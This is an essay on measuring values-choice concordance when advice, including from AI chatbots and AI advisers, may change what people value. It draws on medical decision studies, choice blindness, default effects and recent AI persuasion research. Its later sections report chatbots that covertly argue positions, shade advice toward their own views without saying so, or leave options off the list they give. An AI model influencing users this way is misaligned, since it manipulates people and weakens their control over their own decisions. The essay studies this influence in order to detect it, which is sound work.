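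A low score does not prove independence either. In the knee experiment, a participant could truthfully have answered that nobody pressured her, even though a randomly chosen recommendation had changed which treatment she wanted.

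## When advice changes the values being measured

In the knee ligament experiment, a randomly chosen recommendation changed how people felt about each treatment as well as which one they preferred. A concordance measure that records values only after the advice will miss such a change, so an adviser can get a perfect score by talking a patient into new priorities and then recommending the option that fits those priorities.

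### The same choice scored twice

The knee patient rated relieving pain 10, avoiding surgery 6 and avoiding a long recovery 4. With the option scores used earlier, exercise beat surgery by 6.8 to 5.1. Suppose she then sees a surgeon who is certain she should have the operation. Afterwards she lowers her rating for avoiding surgery to 2, leaves her other ratings alone, and has the operation.

| | Before the consultation | After the consultation |
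|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain | 10 | 10 |
| Avoid surgery | 6 | 2 |
| Avoid a long recovery | 4 | 4 |
| Surgery's total | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Exercise's total | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Does surgery match her values? | No | Yes |

Her new ratings add up to 16, so surgery's total is now (10 × 9 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 3) ÷ 16 ≈ 6.4. The same operation now counts as a match instead of a mismatch, although only one rating changed.

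The effect on a whole clinic can be large. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients arrive with ratings that favour exercise and 40 with ratings that favour surgery. The surgeon persuades 45 of the 60, who change their ratings and have the operation, and everyone else follows their original ratings. If researchers record values after the advice, all 100 patients match and kappa is 1, but if they record values before it, only 55 match.

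Late measurement is common. The hip and knee survey and the breast surgery survey both asked about goals long after the decision.

### Ratings that drift toward the favoured option

People's ratings can change even without an adviser. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to rate how desirable various job features would be and how much weight they would give to salary, vacation, office and commute. The students then chose between two imaginary offers. One had a private office and a short commute but slightly below-average pay and little vacation. The other had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

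To influence the choice, the researchers put one company in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and swapped the locations for half of the students. The first company was chosen by 92% of the students when it was in the lively area and 28% when it was in the dull one. When the students rated the other features again, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they chose, although the offices, commutes, salaries and vacations had not changed. An adviser who adds one strong attraction to a plan might therefore also change how a leader values the rest of it.

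A second experiment tested whether the shift comes before or after people commit to a choice. The researchers showed another 80 students the offers without the difference in location and told them to put off deciding because one of the companies might be bought. They combined each student's ratings into a score from −1 to 1, with lower scores favouring the job with the better salary and vacation. Students who went on to choose that job averaged −0.07 before seeing the offers, −0.22 while waiting and −0.27 after choosing, so three quarters of the shift came before they committed. Students who chose the other job showed no clear shift while waiting. A baseline recorded before the decision may still be too late if the person has already seen the options.

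Part of such a shift can be a statistical illusion. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about a person's preferences that the first rating missed. The second rating will then tend to move toward the choice even if their preferences never changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of methods, explains that researchers can avoid this problem by studying choices that do not reflect people's preferences.

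*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan. Participants thought they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see consciously, but the options were dummies, so their choices were arbitrary. They still came to like what they had "chosen" more, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice. If the same holds for leaders, their later ratings will fit a decision better when an AI adviser lets them feel they made it than when the adviser openly decides.

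### Defending an answer one did not give

People often fail to notice when someone swaps their choice for another, an effect called choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues first reported it in 2005. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their experiment. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and still hadn't detected 70% after the experiment ended. Some justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had.

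The trick also works with moral opinions, which matter more than a preference between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of some statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email and internet traffic should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

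Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. The average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the scale from 1 to 9, and participants missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at either end. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals.

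Accepting a reversed answer does not prove that a person's values have changed. Some participants may have trusted the form more than their memory, and those with more extreme ratings noticed the reversals more often. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a fluent explanation shows a view is the speaker's own. It also suggests that a leader's stated priorities should be recorded somewhere besides the AI adviser, because a leader who heard them read back wrongly might defend the wrong version.

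### A box already ticked

Defaults, options that take effect unless someone changes them, can shift what patients say they value in real decisions. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) studied 132 outpatients with incurable lung and chest diseases. Each filled in an advance directive, a legal document that tells doctors what care to give if the patient can no longer decide. On the form, they could choose either extending life or relieving pain and suffering as the overall aim of their care.

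The researchers randomly gave each patient a form with comfort already ticked, life extension already ticked, or nothing ticked. Patients could cross out the ticked answer and choose another. The table shows the percentage of patients returning a completed form who chose comfort. It also shows the results of a later trial with 515 seriously ill patients, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020).

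| Trial | Comfort ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 77 | 61 | 43 |
| 2020 | 63.5 | 49.5 | 37.5 |

More than a quarter of patients in the first trial and almost half in the second did not return a valid form. When the researchers counted these patients as not choosing comfort, the gap between the two defaults shrank to 19 percentage points in the first trial and 12 in the second. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found a similar effect among Chinese cancer patients, who chose comfort much less often. About 33% chose it when it was already ticked, compared with 16% when the form had no default.

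These trials are especially relevant to concordance because the form records a goal as well as a choice of treatment. If researchers later compared a patient's care with the directive, they would count care that followed it as matching the patient's values, even if a randomly assigned tick on the form had led the patient to choose that goal.

Questionnaires about feelings did not reveal the influence either. Average satisfaction in the first trial was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups, and the second trial found no difference in decisional conflict.

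### What chatbots do to judgments and opinions

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions do not fit their values.

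Two of these conditions closely resemble parts of an informed choice. Accurate beliefs correspond to relevant knowledge, and actions that fit one's values correspond to concordance. But Marteau's definition does not separately require value judgments to be authentic. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows that the forest matters ecologically but, under pressure from an AI, unconsciously adopts the view that economic needs should come first. If the person then supports the development, the MMIC would record good knowledge, a positive attitude and a matching action, and would therefore classify the choice as informed.

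The researchers could seldom see users' values in the conversations, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. For value judgments, they looked for users who handed moral questions to the chatbot, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

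Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software. The average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a leader who asks what a company should care about. The paper gives no rate for that kind of conversation.

User approval is a poor safeguard. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, as did those in which users had evidently adopted false beliefs. The thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that went against their values. The researchers often identified these cases from users' expressions of regret. Approval seems to fall when people notice a problem, so it cannot reveal an influence they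 don't notice.

To tell whether a chatbot changes people's views, researchers need to know what those views were beforehand. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recorded them for 3,160 American voters, who used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some voters, chosen at random, used a version that secretly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

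| | Change in the direction argued, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 21 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

These figures come from a single question about a payment of $1,500 a month, with answers treated as votes. On a three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

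Covert argument had little effect partly because people rarely encountered it. Forty percent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The effect was also small among people who received covert arguments because of their assignment, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

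This is reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into unrelated conversations, but less so about advisers. A leader who asks an AI for strategic advice has already raised the subject and may discuss it for an hour. A closer comparison is a smaller experiment in the same study, in which researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

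The results may still overstate how much an AI could change a leader's priorities. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. A chief executive's long-held view about layoffs would probably be harder to change.

### Learning or capture

A baseline taken before the advice can show that a person's stated values changed, but not whether the change was good. Suppose the knee patient had rated avoiding surgery 6 because she thought one person in three has a serious complication. The surgeon tells her that fewer than 5 in 100 do, and her rating drops to 2. Her ratings are the same as in the first example, where the surgeon expressed certainty but gave her no new information. Judged against the baseline, her operation is a mismatch in both cases, even though she learned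 something in this one and the surgeon's priorities may have replaced her own in the other.

Treating every change as damage would also contradict the IPDAS definition of decision quality, which is based on how well a choice fits a person's informed values. Nobody can record those values before the person has the information. Good advisers also help people discover what they care about. A patient whose surgeon asks what she misses most might realise that she cares more about gardening than about avoiding an operation. Under a strict baseline, that change would count against the surgeon.

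Recording values twice before the recommendation solves part of the problem. The patient rates her goals at the start, after reading balanced facts, and again after hearing the surgeon's recommendation. A change between the first two ratings probably reflects the facts, while a later change needs another explanation. A knowledge test at each stage would also help. If her answer about complications changed along with her rating, learning is a plausible explanation, but less so if she knew the right figure all along. This approach still cannot identify cases where the surgeon's questions taught her something about herself while they discussed the recommendation.

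Random assignment gives clearer evidence about groups. The ticked box in the advance directives contained no information about patients' illnesses, so learning medical facts cannot explain the difference between the groups. Researchers could similarly give people the same facts and randomly vary an AI's recommendation. The result would show how much the AI can change people's values in general, but not whether it had changed a particular leader's values.

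### Asking again later

If making a decision or having a persuasive conversation has temporarily distorted someone's ratings, the ratings should return toward the baseline after a delay. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, found this for ratings of how desirable the features of a job were. The return also suggests that the original drift was not only a statistical illusion. If later ratings had simply picked up preferences that the first rating missed, those preferences should still have shown up a week later.

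Importance ratings, which are closer to what the hip and knee instrument records, recovered less clearly. In the first experiment, 28 students gave the aspects that counted against their eventual choice an average importance of 5.7 out of 8 before they saw the offers, 4.6 when they chose, and 4.8 a week later. By then the students had learned that both imaginary companies had moved away, so they no longer had a choice to justify. A leader who has announced a merger still has to defend it, so the leader's ratings may take longer to recover.

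How long a shift lasts does not reliably show whether it is learning or capture. The slanted conversations about social media still had an effect after three weeks, and *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. Learning can also fade, because people forget facts. Many women in the German mammography trial could no longer pass the knowledge test after three months. Waiting is therefore most useful for catching brief distortions, if the decision can wait.

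### Asking through someone else

The person who gives the advice should not also ask about values. A surgeon who has just recommended an operation may word the questions to favor it, and the patient may give the answers she thinks the surgeon wants. An interviewer who does not know the recommendation removes both problems. Using a different method the second time, such as dividing 100 points among goals instead of rating each one, also makes it harder for the patient to repeat her earlier answers from memory.

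Independent questioning can't undo the adviser's earlier influence on the patient. If the surgeon has fully persuaded her, she will tell any interviewer the same thing. The interviewer could therefore ask about other decisions that involve the same value. If she now says that avoiding surgery hardly matters for her knee, but would still put up with a lot of pain to avoid shoulder surgery, her new rating may apply only to the knee decision. She might also have a good reason for treating the joints differently, so the interviewer should discuss the inconsistency with her rather than draw a conclusion from it alone.

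A leader could also hear from a second adviser who favours the other option, but this could replace one influence with another. In the basic income study, one open conversation moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations and opponents 0.22 standard deviations away from their original positions. If a leader's priorities change to match whichever AI they consulted last, the leader probably has no settled priority on that question.

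### Endorsement once the influence is known

Another test is to tell people how they were influenced and ask whether they stand by their answer. This is appealing because it leaves the decision to the person whose values are at stake. If a patient changes her mind after learning that her surgeon earns more from operations, that is good evidence that she would not have knowingly accepted the influence.

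Continued endorsement is much weaker evidence. After the patients in the first advance directive trial returned their forms, an investigator explained the defaults, read their choices back to them and offered to change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider. One returned a new form that changed only who would make decisions for him, and the other never returned one. The share of patients who stood by each goal therefore differed between the groups given opposite defaults, and the only systematic difference between those groups was the form they had received.

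Offering people the chance to change an answer may be too weak a test, because keeping the answer takes no effort. In *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), well-educated volunteers completed an imaginary advance directive with defaults. Some learned about the defaults only afterwards, including that other people had received the opposite ones, and then filled in the whole form again with nothing ticked. On average, across five treatments such as feeding tubes and dialysis, 47.3% of those who had started with the comfort default declined treatment on the blank form, compared with 36.3% of those who had started with the life-extending default. That gap of 11 percentage points was about two thirds of the original 16.7.

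In the same experiment, the defaults had no clear effect on the volunteers' overall goal. Around 80% chose comfort whichever default they received. This differs from the trials with patients, perhaps because the volunteers had firmer views, but it fits the idea that broad values can be more stable than the specific choices people base on them.

Knowing that advice comes from an AI does not seem to help much either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive policy messages were. The chatbot in the open conversation about basic income also shifted people's views even though they recognised that it was trying to persuade them.

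Halpern and colleagues interpret endorsement more generously, suggesting that many patients have no deep-seated preference about end-of-life care and are content to be guided. If so, the default overrode no preference, and it may be wrong to call the result capture. This defence is reasonable for a patient whose baseline was blank or uncertain. It is much less convincing for someone who recorded a clear priority before the advice and now endorses a different one, but cannot point to anything they have learned.

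## Applying the measures to a leader advised by AI

No published study appears to have tested whether a leader who takes advice from an AI still chooses according to their own priorities, but researchers have tried several parts of such a test separately. Weinberg, in a book on British politicians, measured the basic values of more than 150 MPs and hundreds of local councillors, which shows that at least some leaders will answer questions about what matters to them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), online participants play city managers who make a forecast, receive advice from an AI or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. The forecasts record the participants' judgment before and after advice, but they are predictions of what will happen and don't measure what a manager cares about.

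In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some of them then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. The leanings were a good baseline, since they predicted the choices of people without a chatbot in 29 of 30 tasks. But because a leaning toward one option is not a priority, we can't tell from the experiment whether people who moved away from their first leaning made choices that fitted their values better or worse.

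### Correct voting

Political scientists have a measure much closer to values-choice concordance. In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) proposed counting a vote as "correct" if it goes to the candidate the voter would have chosen with full information.

*An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) describes two ways to check whether a vote fits the voter's own values. In the first, people voted in a mock election, read everything available about two of the candidates, and then said whether they would keep their vote. A vote counted as correct if the voter would keep it, and about two thirds did. The second uses survey answers, so it also works for real elections. Researchers record the voter's views, estimate how much each issue matters to the voter, and determine each candidate's positions. They then calculate a weighted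 score for each candidate, as in multicriteria decision analysis. The correct vote is for the candidate with the highest score.

Lau and colleagues determined where candidates stood by averaging the perceptions of survey respondents with above-median political knowledge. This is a practical substitute for an agreed fact sheet, but a successful campaign can mislead knowledgeable people too.

On average, 75% of voters chose correctly in the nine presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, with a low of about 51% in 1980 and a high of just over 85% in 2004. Voters were 24 percentage points more likely to choose correctly when the candidates' policies differed greatly than when they did not differ. The most politically knowledgeable voters were 20 points more likely to choose correctly than the least knowledgeable. *The Role of Education in Political Information Processing and Correct Voting* (Goubin,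 Lau and colleagues, 2025) examines whether education gives some citizens an advantage. People evidently make mismatched choices without an AI adviser, especially when they know little or the options are similar, so an adviser is not the cause of every mismatched choice a leader makes.

The two checks agreed on just over 74% of votes in the original experiments, so about one verdict in four depended on which check was used. Weighting issues by importance made little difference. Candidates' scores correlated 0.46 with how warmly voters felt about them when issues were weighted, and 0.45 when every issue counted equally. Weights would probably matter more for a leader. Voters often want opposite things, such as higher or lower taxes, which is enough to separate the candidates without weights. A chief executive and an AI adviser may both favour profits and secure jobs, and differ only in how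 much of one they would give up for the other.

### Agreement on decisions and on reasons

An adviser can prefer the same decision as a person but for different reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement on the decision from agreement on the reasons in a study of 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma set two values against each other. In one, a person could go to a close friend's birthday party, which fits caring about people close to them, or stay home to prepare a work presentation, which fits wanting to achieve. Participants filled in a 21-item values questionnaire, and their "value-favored" option in each dilemma was the one that fit the value they scored higher on.

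Participants then read replies from three AI advisers and chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows what each adviser would tell someone who puts friends above achievement, and how often participants chose that kind of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

| Adviser agrees with the person's | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend | 31 |
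| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens one's reputation | 29 |
| Reason only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself | 40 |

The most popular adviser used people's own values to argue against the option those values favoured. Its popularity may be healthy, since people often seek advice to hear an alternative, but it also suggests that an AI could persuade a leader to accept a plan by describing it in terms of the leader's own priorities. A leader who follows the adviser that agreed only on the decision gets the right plan this time, but the adviser's reasons may lead to the wrong plan later. A test for leaders should therefore record both the choice and the reasons for it.

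A less interesting explanation for the result is that participants' measured values may not have matched the choices they would make. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch is possible, and they did not ask participants which option they would choose themselves. Someone who scores high on caring for friends might still stay home before an important presentation, and the "reason only" adviser would then be right about both that person's values and their choice. General values are thus a weak basis for predicting a particular choice, and it would be better to ask leaders about the goals at stake in the kind of decision they face.

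Agreement also did not make people willing to hand over control. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when an adviser would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

### A protocol for one leader

The protocol below is an untested illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the chief executive of a manufacturing company regularly decides what to do with struggling plants and consults an AI about each one.

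1. Researchers choose a class of decisions that recurs and agree with her on the goals at stake. Here they are keeping jobs, making a profit and acting quickly.
2. Before she consults the AI, she divides 100 points among the goals. Someone independent keeps the record.
3. Researchers estimate the AI's priorities from its recommendations on practice cases, in conversations that contain no information about her.
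4. Independent raters score how well each option serves each goal. They know neither set of priorities and have not seen the AI's advice.
5. She answers factual questions about the options, which someone other than the AI has written.
6. Researchers record her first leaning, the AI's recommendation, her choice and her reasons.
7. Some months later, an interviewer who does not know what the AI recommended asks her to divide the 100 points again.

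The leader fixes her weights before choosing, so the standard for judging her choices is independent of them. This avoids the main flaw of regression scores, which derive the standard from the same choices it is used to judge. The later interview is used to check whether her priorities have moved toward the AI's.

Suppose she gives jobs 50 points, profit 30 and speed 20, and the researchers estimate that the AI's recommendations fit weights of 20, 50 and 30. She must choose between closing one plant and refitting it. The raters score both options from 0 to 10.

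| Goal | Closing | Refitting | Her weight | AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep jobs | 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Make a profit | 8 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Act quickly | 7 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Refitting scores higher than closing with her weights (6.7 to 4.8), but lower with the AI's weights (5.3 to 6.5). Her choice in this case is therefore some evidence of whose priorities prevailed.

### Estimating the AI's priorities

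Asking the AI what it values does not reliably show how it will act. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) had language models state whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, then choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between statements and actions, the best model averaged 0.56 and the worst 0.18. These were older models, but newer ones would need to pass the same test before anyone relied on their stated values.

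Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, infer priorities from recommendations instead. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in one query, how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they asked what the patient should do. A model that recommends emergency care even at a low probability behaves as if missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit. If a missed emergency is R times as costly as an unnecessary visit, the model should recommend emergency care when

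probability × R > 1 − probability, or probability > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

The same reasoning would work for a company. Suppose an AI recommends recalling a product when it puts the chance of a dangerous defect at 20%, but not at 10%. Its recommendations then imply that a missed defect is between 4 and 9 times as bad as a needless recall.

An AI might recommend closing a plant because its recommendations give little weight to jobs or because it forecasts that the refit will fail. Only the first is a difference in priorities, so the two questions need to be separated. For decisions about plants, researchers would ask the AI for its own scores on each goal in one conversation and for a recommendation in another. They could then use a regression to find the weights that best connect the two. A regression is suitable here because the aim is to describe the recommendations, not to judge them.

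Yamin and colleagues found that default priorities differed between models and changed with how much a model reasoned. A software update could therefore change the priorities behind a leader's advice without anyone intending it, and researchers would have to repeat the estimate after each update. Telling a model which trade-off to use generally moved its recommendations in the right direction. Some models followed the instruction closely, but Claude models moved less than instructed. A leader who states her priorities to an AI will probably get better advice, but she can't assume that the advice fully reflects them.

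Researchers also need to make the AI pick a side, because its ordinary advice may not reveal its position. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions. On public policy, Muse Glimmer and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave no verdict in about 88% of replies to users. But when the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the same questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

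The same study offers a way to measure how much of that position gets into the advice. The researchers asked each question with the user leaning toward each side, then scored the replies from −4 to 4, where positive scores favour the side the model picked when forced to choose. If T is the score when the user leans toward the model's side and A is the score when the user leans away from it, then

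influence of the model's position = (T + A) ÷ 2

influence of the user's leaning = (T − A) ÷ 2

Suppose an AI's advice scores 3 when the executive leans toward the AI's side and 1 when she leans away. The influence of the AI's position is the average of the two scores, 2, and the influence of her leaning is half the difference between them, 1. An AI that echoed her leaning might score 3.5 and −3.5, so its position would have an influence of 0 and her leaning an influence of 3.5.

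On public policy, three of the six models mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok 4.6 argued for its own position more than the others did. Users would often have had trouble noticing this, since 85% of the replies to hypothetical questions that argued against the user's stated position did not disclose that the model had a position of its own.

One recommendation per case is not enough to estimate an AI's priorities. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what various countries should do in nuclear crises and related situations, repeating each question five times with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Claude was among the least forceful models in these crises, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Researchers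 should therefore draw the practice cases from the same class of decisions as the real ones and repeat each case several times. If the AI's answers still vary widely, it may have no stable priorities to estimate, and researchers could then only compare the executive's choices with the particular recommendations she received.

### Scoring 40 decisions

Over several years, the executive makes 40 decisions of this kind. In 28 of them, her priorities and the AI's favour the same option, so only her choices in the other 12 can indicate whose priorities she followed.

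| | Decisions | Her choice fits her priorities | Her choice fits the AI's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets favour the same option | 28 | 26 | 26 |
| The sets favour different options | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 35 | 29 |

Her overall concordance is 35 out of 40, or 88%. But if her choices had matched the AI's priorities instead of her own in all 12 informative decisions, she would still have scored 26 out of 40, or 65%. The overall figure depends heavily on how often the two sets of priorities happen to agree, so the test should use only those 12 decisions.

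Her own priorities won nine of those. If each decision had been equally likely to go either way, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of results. Her priorities would win exactly nine times in 220 of them, ten times in 66, eleven times in 12 and all twelve times in one:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 = 0.073

Chance alone would therefore produce nine or more wins about 7% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time (79 ÷ 4,096). By the usual 5% threshold, only ten or more wins would count as evidence that her priorities carry more weight than the AI's.

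Nine wins should not count as evidence against her either, because the result is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. If she follows her own priorities in three out of four such decisions, she would reach ten wins out of 12 only 39% of the time, so the test would usually fail to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 23 informative decisions, with at least 16 wins. If three decisions in ten are informative, they would have to record about 77 decisions in total.

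Even a clear result describes only the executive's usual pattern. If two of her 12 decisions followed the AI's priorities rather than her own, and those two were to close the company's largest plants, she would want to know which two they were. Researchers should give her a list of such decisions along with the count.

The count also depends on sorting the decisions correctly. If two ways of measuring her priorities disagreed as often as the two measures of correct voting did, about three of the 12 verdicts would depend on which one was used. One precaution is to collect her priorities in two ways, such as points and ratings, and keep only the decisions in which both favour the same option by a clear margin.

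### Other explanations for the result

An executive might go against her stated priorities because she was tired, under pressure from the board or mistaken about the facts. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers could withhold its advice from some decisions at random, as Conlon and Schwardmann withheld the chatbot from some participants. Suppose she receives advice on a random half of 24 informative decisions. She follows her priorities in 11 of the 12 decisions she makes without advice and six of the 12 she makes with it. If the advice made no difference, a gap this large in this direction would arise only about 3% of the time. The 12 advised decisions alone would not have shown that the AI was changing her choices.

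A leader may not want to go without AI advice on half of her important decisions. She could instead record a provisional choice before reading the advice. This is easier to arrange, but recording a choice may change how she responds to the advice, and she might have changed her mind even without the advice.

Asking her how much the AI influenced her cannot replace either design. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but donations to charity did not differ between those who received AI advice, human advice or none.

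The knowledge test helps to find a different kind of failure, a choice based on a false belief. If the executive closes the plant, she may have come to care less about jobs, or she may wrongly believe that most of the workers will find new posts within the company. To tell which, researchers can ask her to score the options herself. If she scores closing the plant 8 for keeping jobs and the raters score it 2, her choice may fit her priorities, given what she believes. In that case she needs better information, and researchers should check whether the AI supplied the false belief.

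The AI may also account for some of her nine wins. If she told it her priorities and it recommended refitting the plant for that reason, she could have matched her priorities just by following its recommendation. To find out whether she is still making the decisions herself, researchers would have to look at decisions in which the AI recommended against the option her priorities favoured, as in the studies of prostate patients and their urologists.

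### Differences between patients and leaders

The medical instruments rely on conditions that leaders' decisions seldom meet. Hundreds of patients face the same choice between surgery and exercise, trials show roughly what each option does, and the choice mainly affects the patient who makes it. A chief executive may face the decision to close a particular plant only once and have to rely on disputed forecasts, and if the plant closes, other people lose their jobs.

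The shortage of comparable decisions is the hardest of these problems to solve. Routine choices, such as which repairs to fund, are more plentiful than plant closures but less important. Researchers could add practice decisions in which the two sets of priorities lead to different choices, so that each one is informative, but people may choose differently when nothing is at stake. Researchers could also combine results from many leaders who use the same AI. This would show whether the AI tends to displace leaders' priorities, but not whether it has displaced this executive's. Her decisions also affect one another, since closing one plant may save the next, so 12 decisions may provide less evidence than 12 independent ones.

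Raters can partly make up for the lack of an agreed fact sheet, but they will disagree. Suppose one rater gives refitting a 5 for keeping jobs instead of a 9. With the executive's weights, refitting's total falls from 6.7 to 4.7, just below the 4.8 for closing, and the decision is no longer informative. The safest rule is to count a decision only if every rater's scores lead to the same verdict, although this would leave fewer than 12 decisions. The raters must also work without the AI that advises the executive, or its forecasts could shape the standard for judging her choice. The knowledge test can cover settled facts, such as how many people work at the plant and what the union contract requires, as well as which forecasts experts dispute.

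An office also brings duties that may conflict with the holder's own values. A chief executive answers to a board, and a mayor may have promised voters something she privately dislikes. Party remains the best predictor of how British MPs vote, although their values matter too. Suppose the executive would personally give jobs 70 points, but her board's strategy implies 50. Advice that pulls her toward 50 looks like good counsel if it is judged by the board's strategy, even though it looks like capture if it is judged by her own values.

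Researchers can ask a leader for two sets of weights, one for herself and one for her office, and check the office weights against public documents such as a company strategy or an election manifesto. They should report both results. This leaves open how far she may use her own judgment in office, which is a political or legal question that a questionnaire can't settle.

Leaders also have reasons to give vague or misleading answers. A politician may not want a record showing that she ranks re-election above public health, and "everything is a priority" is a safe answer. Asking her to divide 100 points among her goals rules out that answer. Keeping the record confidential makes honesty less risky, though a court or a journalist might still obtain it. Researchers can also compare a leader's answers with decisions she made before she began using the AI. If an executive gives jobs 50 points but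 spent ten years closing every plant that lost money, the points probably do not describe how she decides.

Lau and colleagues faced a version of this problem with strategic voters, who back an acceptable candidate to keep out a worse one. They count such votes as true preferences in principle but concede that surveys can hardly distinguish them from mistakes. In earlier work, researchers checked whether this mattered by replacing people's votes with how much they liked each candidate, and the conclusions did not change. An interviewer could similarly ask the executive in private which plan she would choose if nobody else would react to it.

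### Options the leader never sees

An AI adviser that draws up the list of options can make its priorities appear to match the executive's. Suppose it offers only closure and a slow sale, and never mentions refitting the plant. The raters give the slow sale 4 for jobs, 2 for profit and 3 for speed. Closure now wins by 4.8 to 3.2 with the executive's weights and by 6.5 to 2.7 with the AI's. The decision joins the 28 in which both sets of weights favour the same option, and closing the plant counts as fitting her values.

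Something like this has happened when people ask chatbots how to vote. Before a national election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). In more than 56% of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Several parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025). A voter who did not already know of those parties would have had no reason to ask about them. In a newer analysis, chatbots still tended to favour certain parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

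Researchers could also adapt the Dutch test to check a leader's AI adviser. They could give the AI invented profiles of leaders with known priorities, and compare its shortlists with the options that best fit each profile according to independent raters' scores. If an option that suits many of the profiles almost never appears on the shortlists, the AI is probably filtering it out.

For real decisions, the executive could write down her own options before consulting the AI, and her staff could add others. The raters would then score the full list, including anything the AI had left out. If the list includes refitting the plant, her decision to close it would again count as a mismatch.

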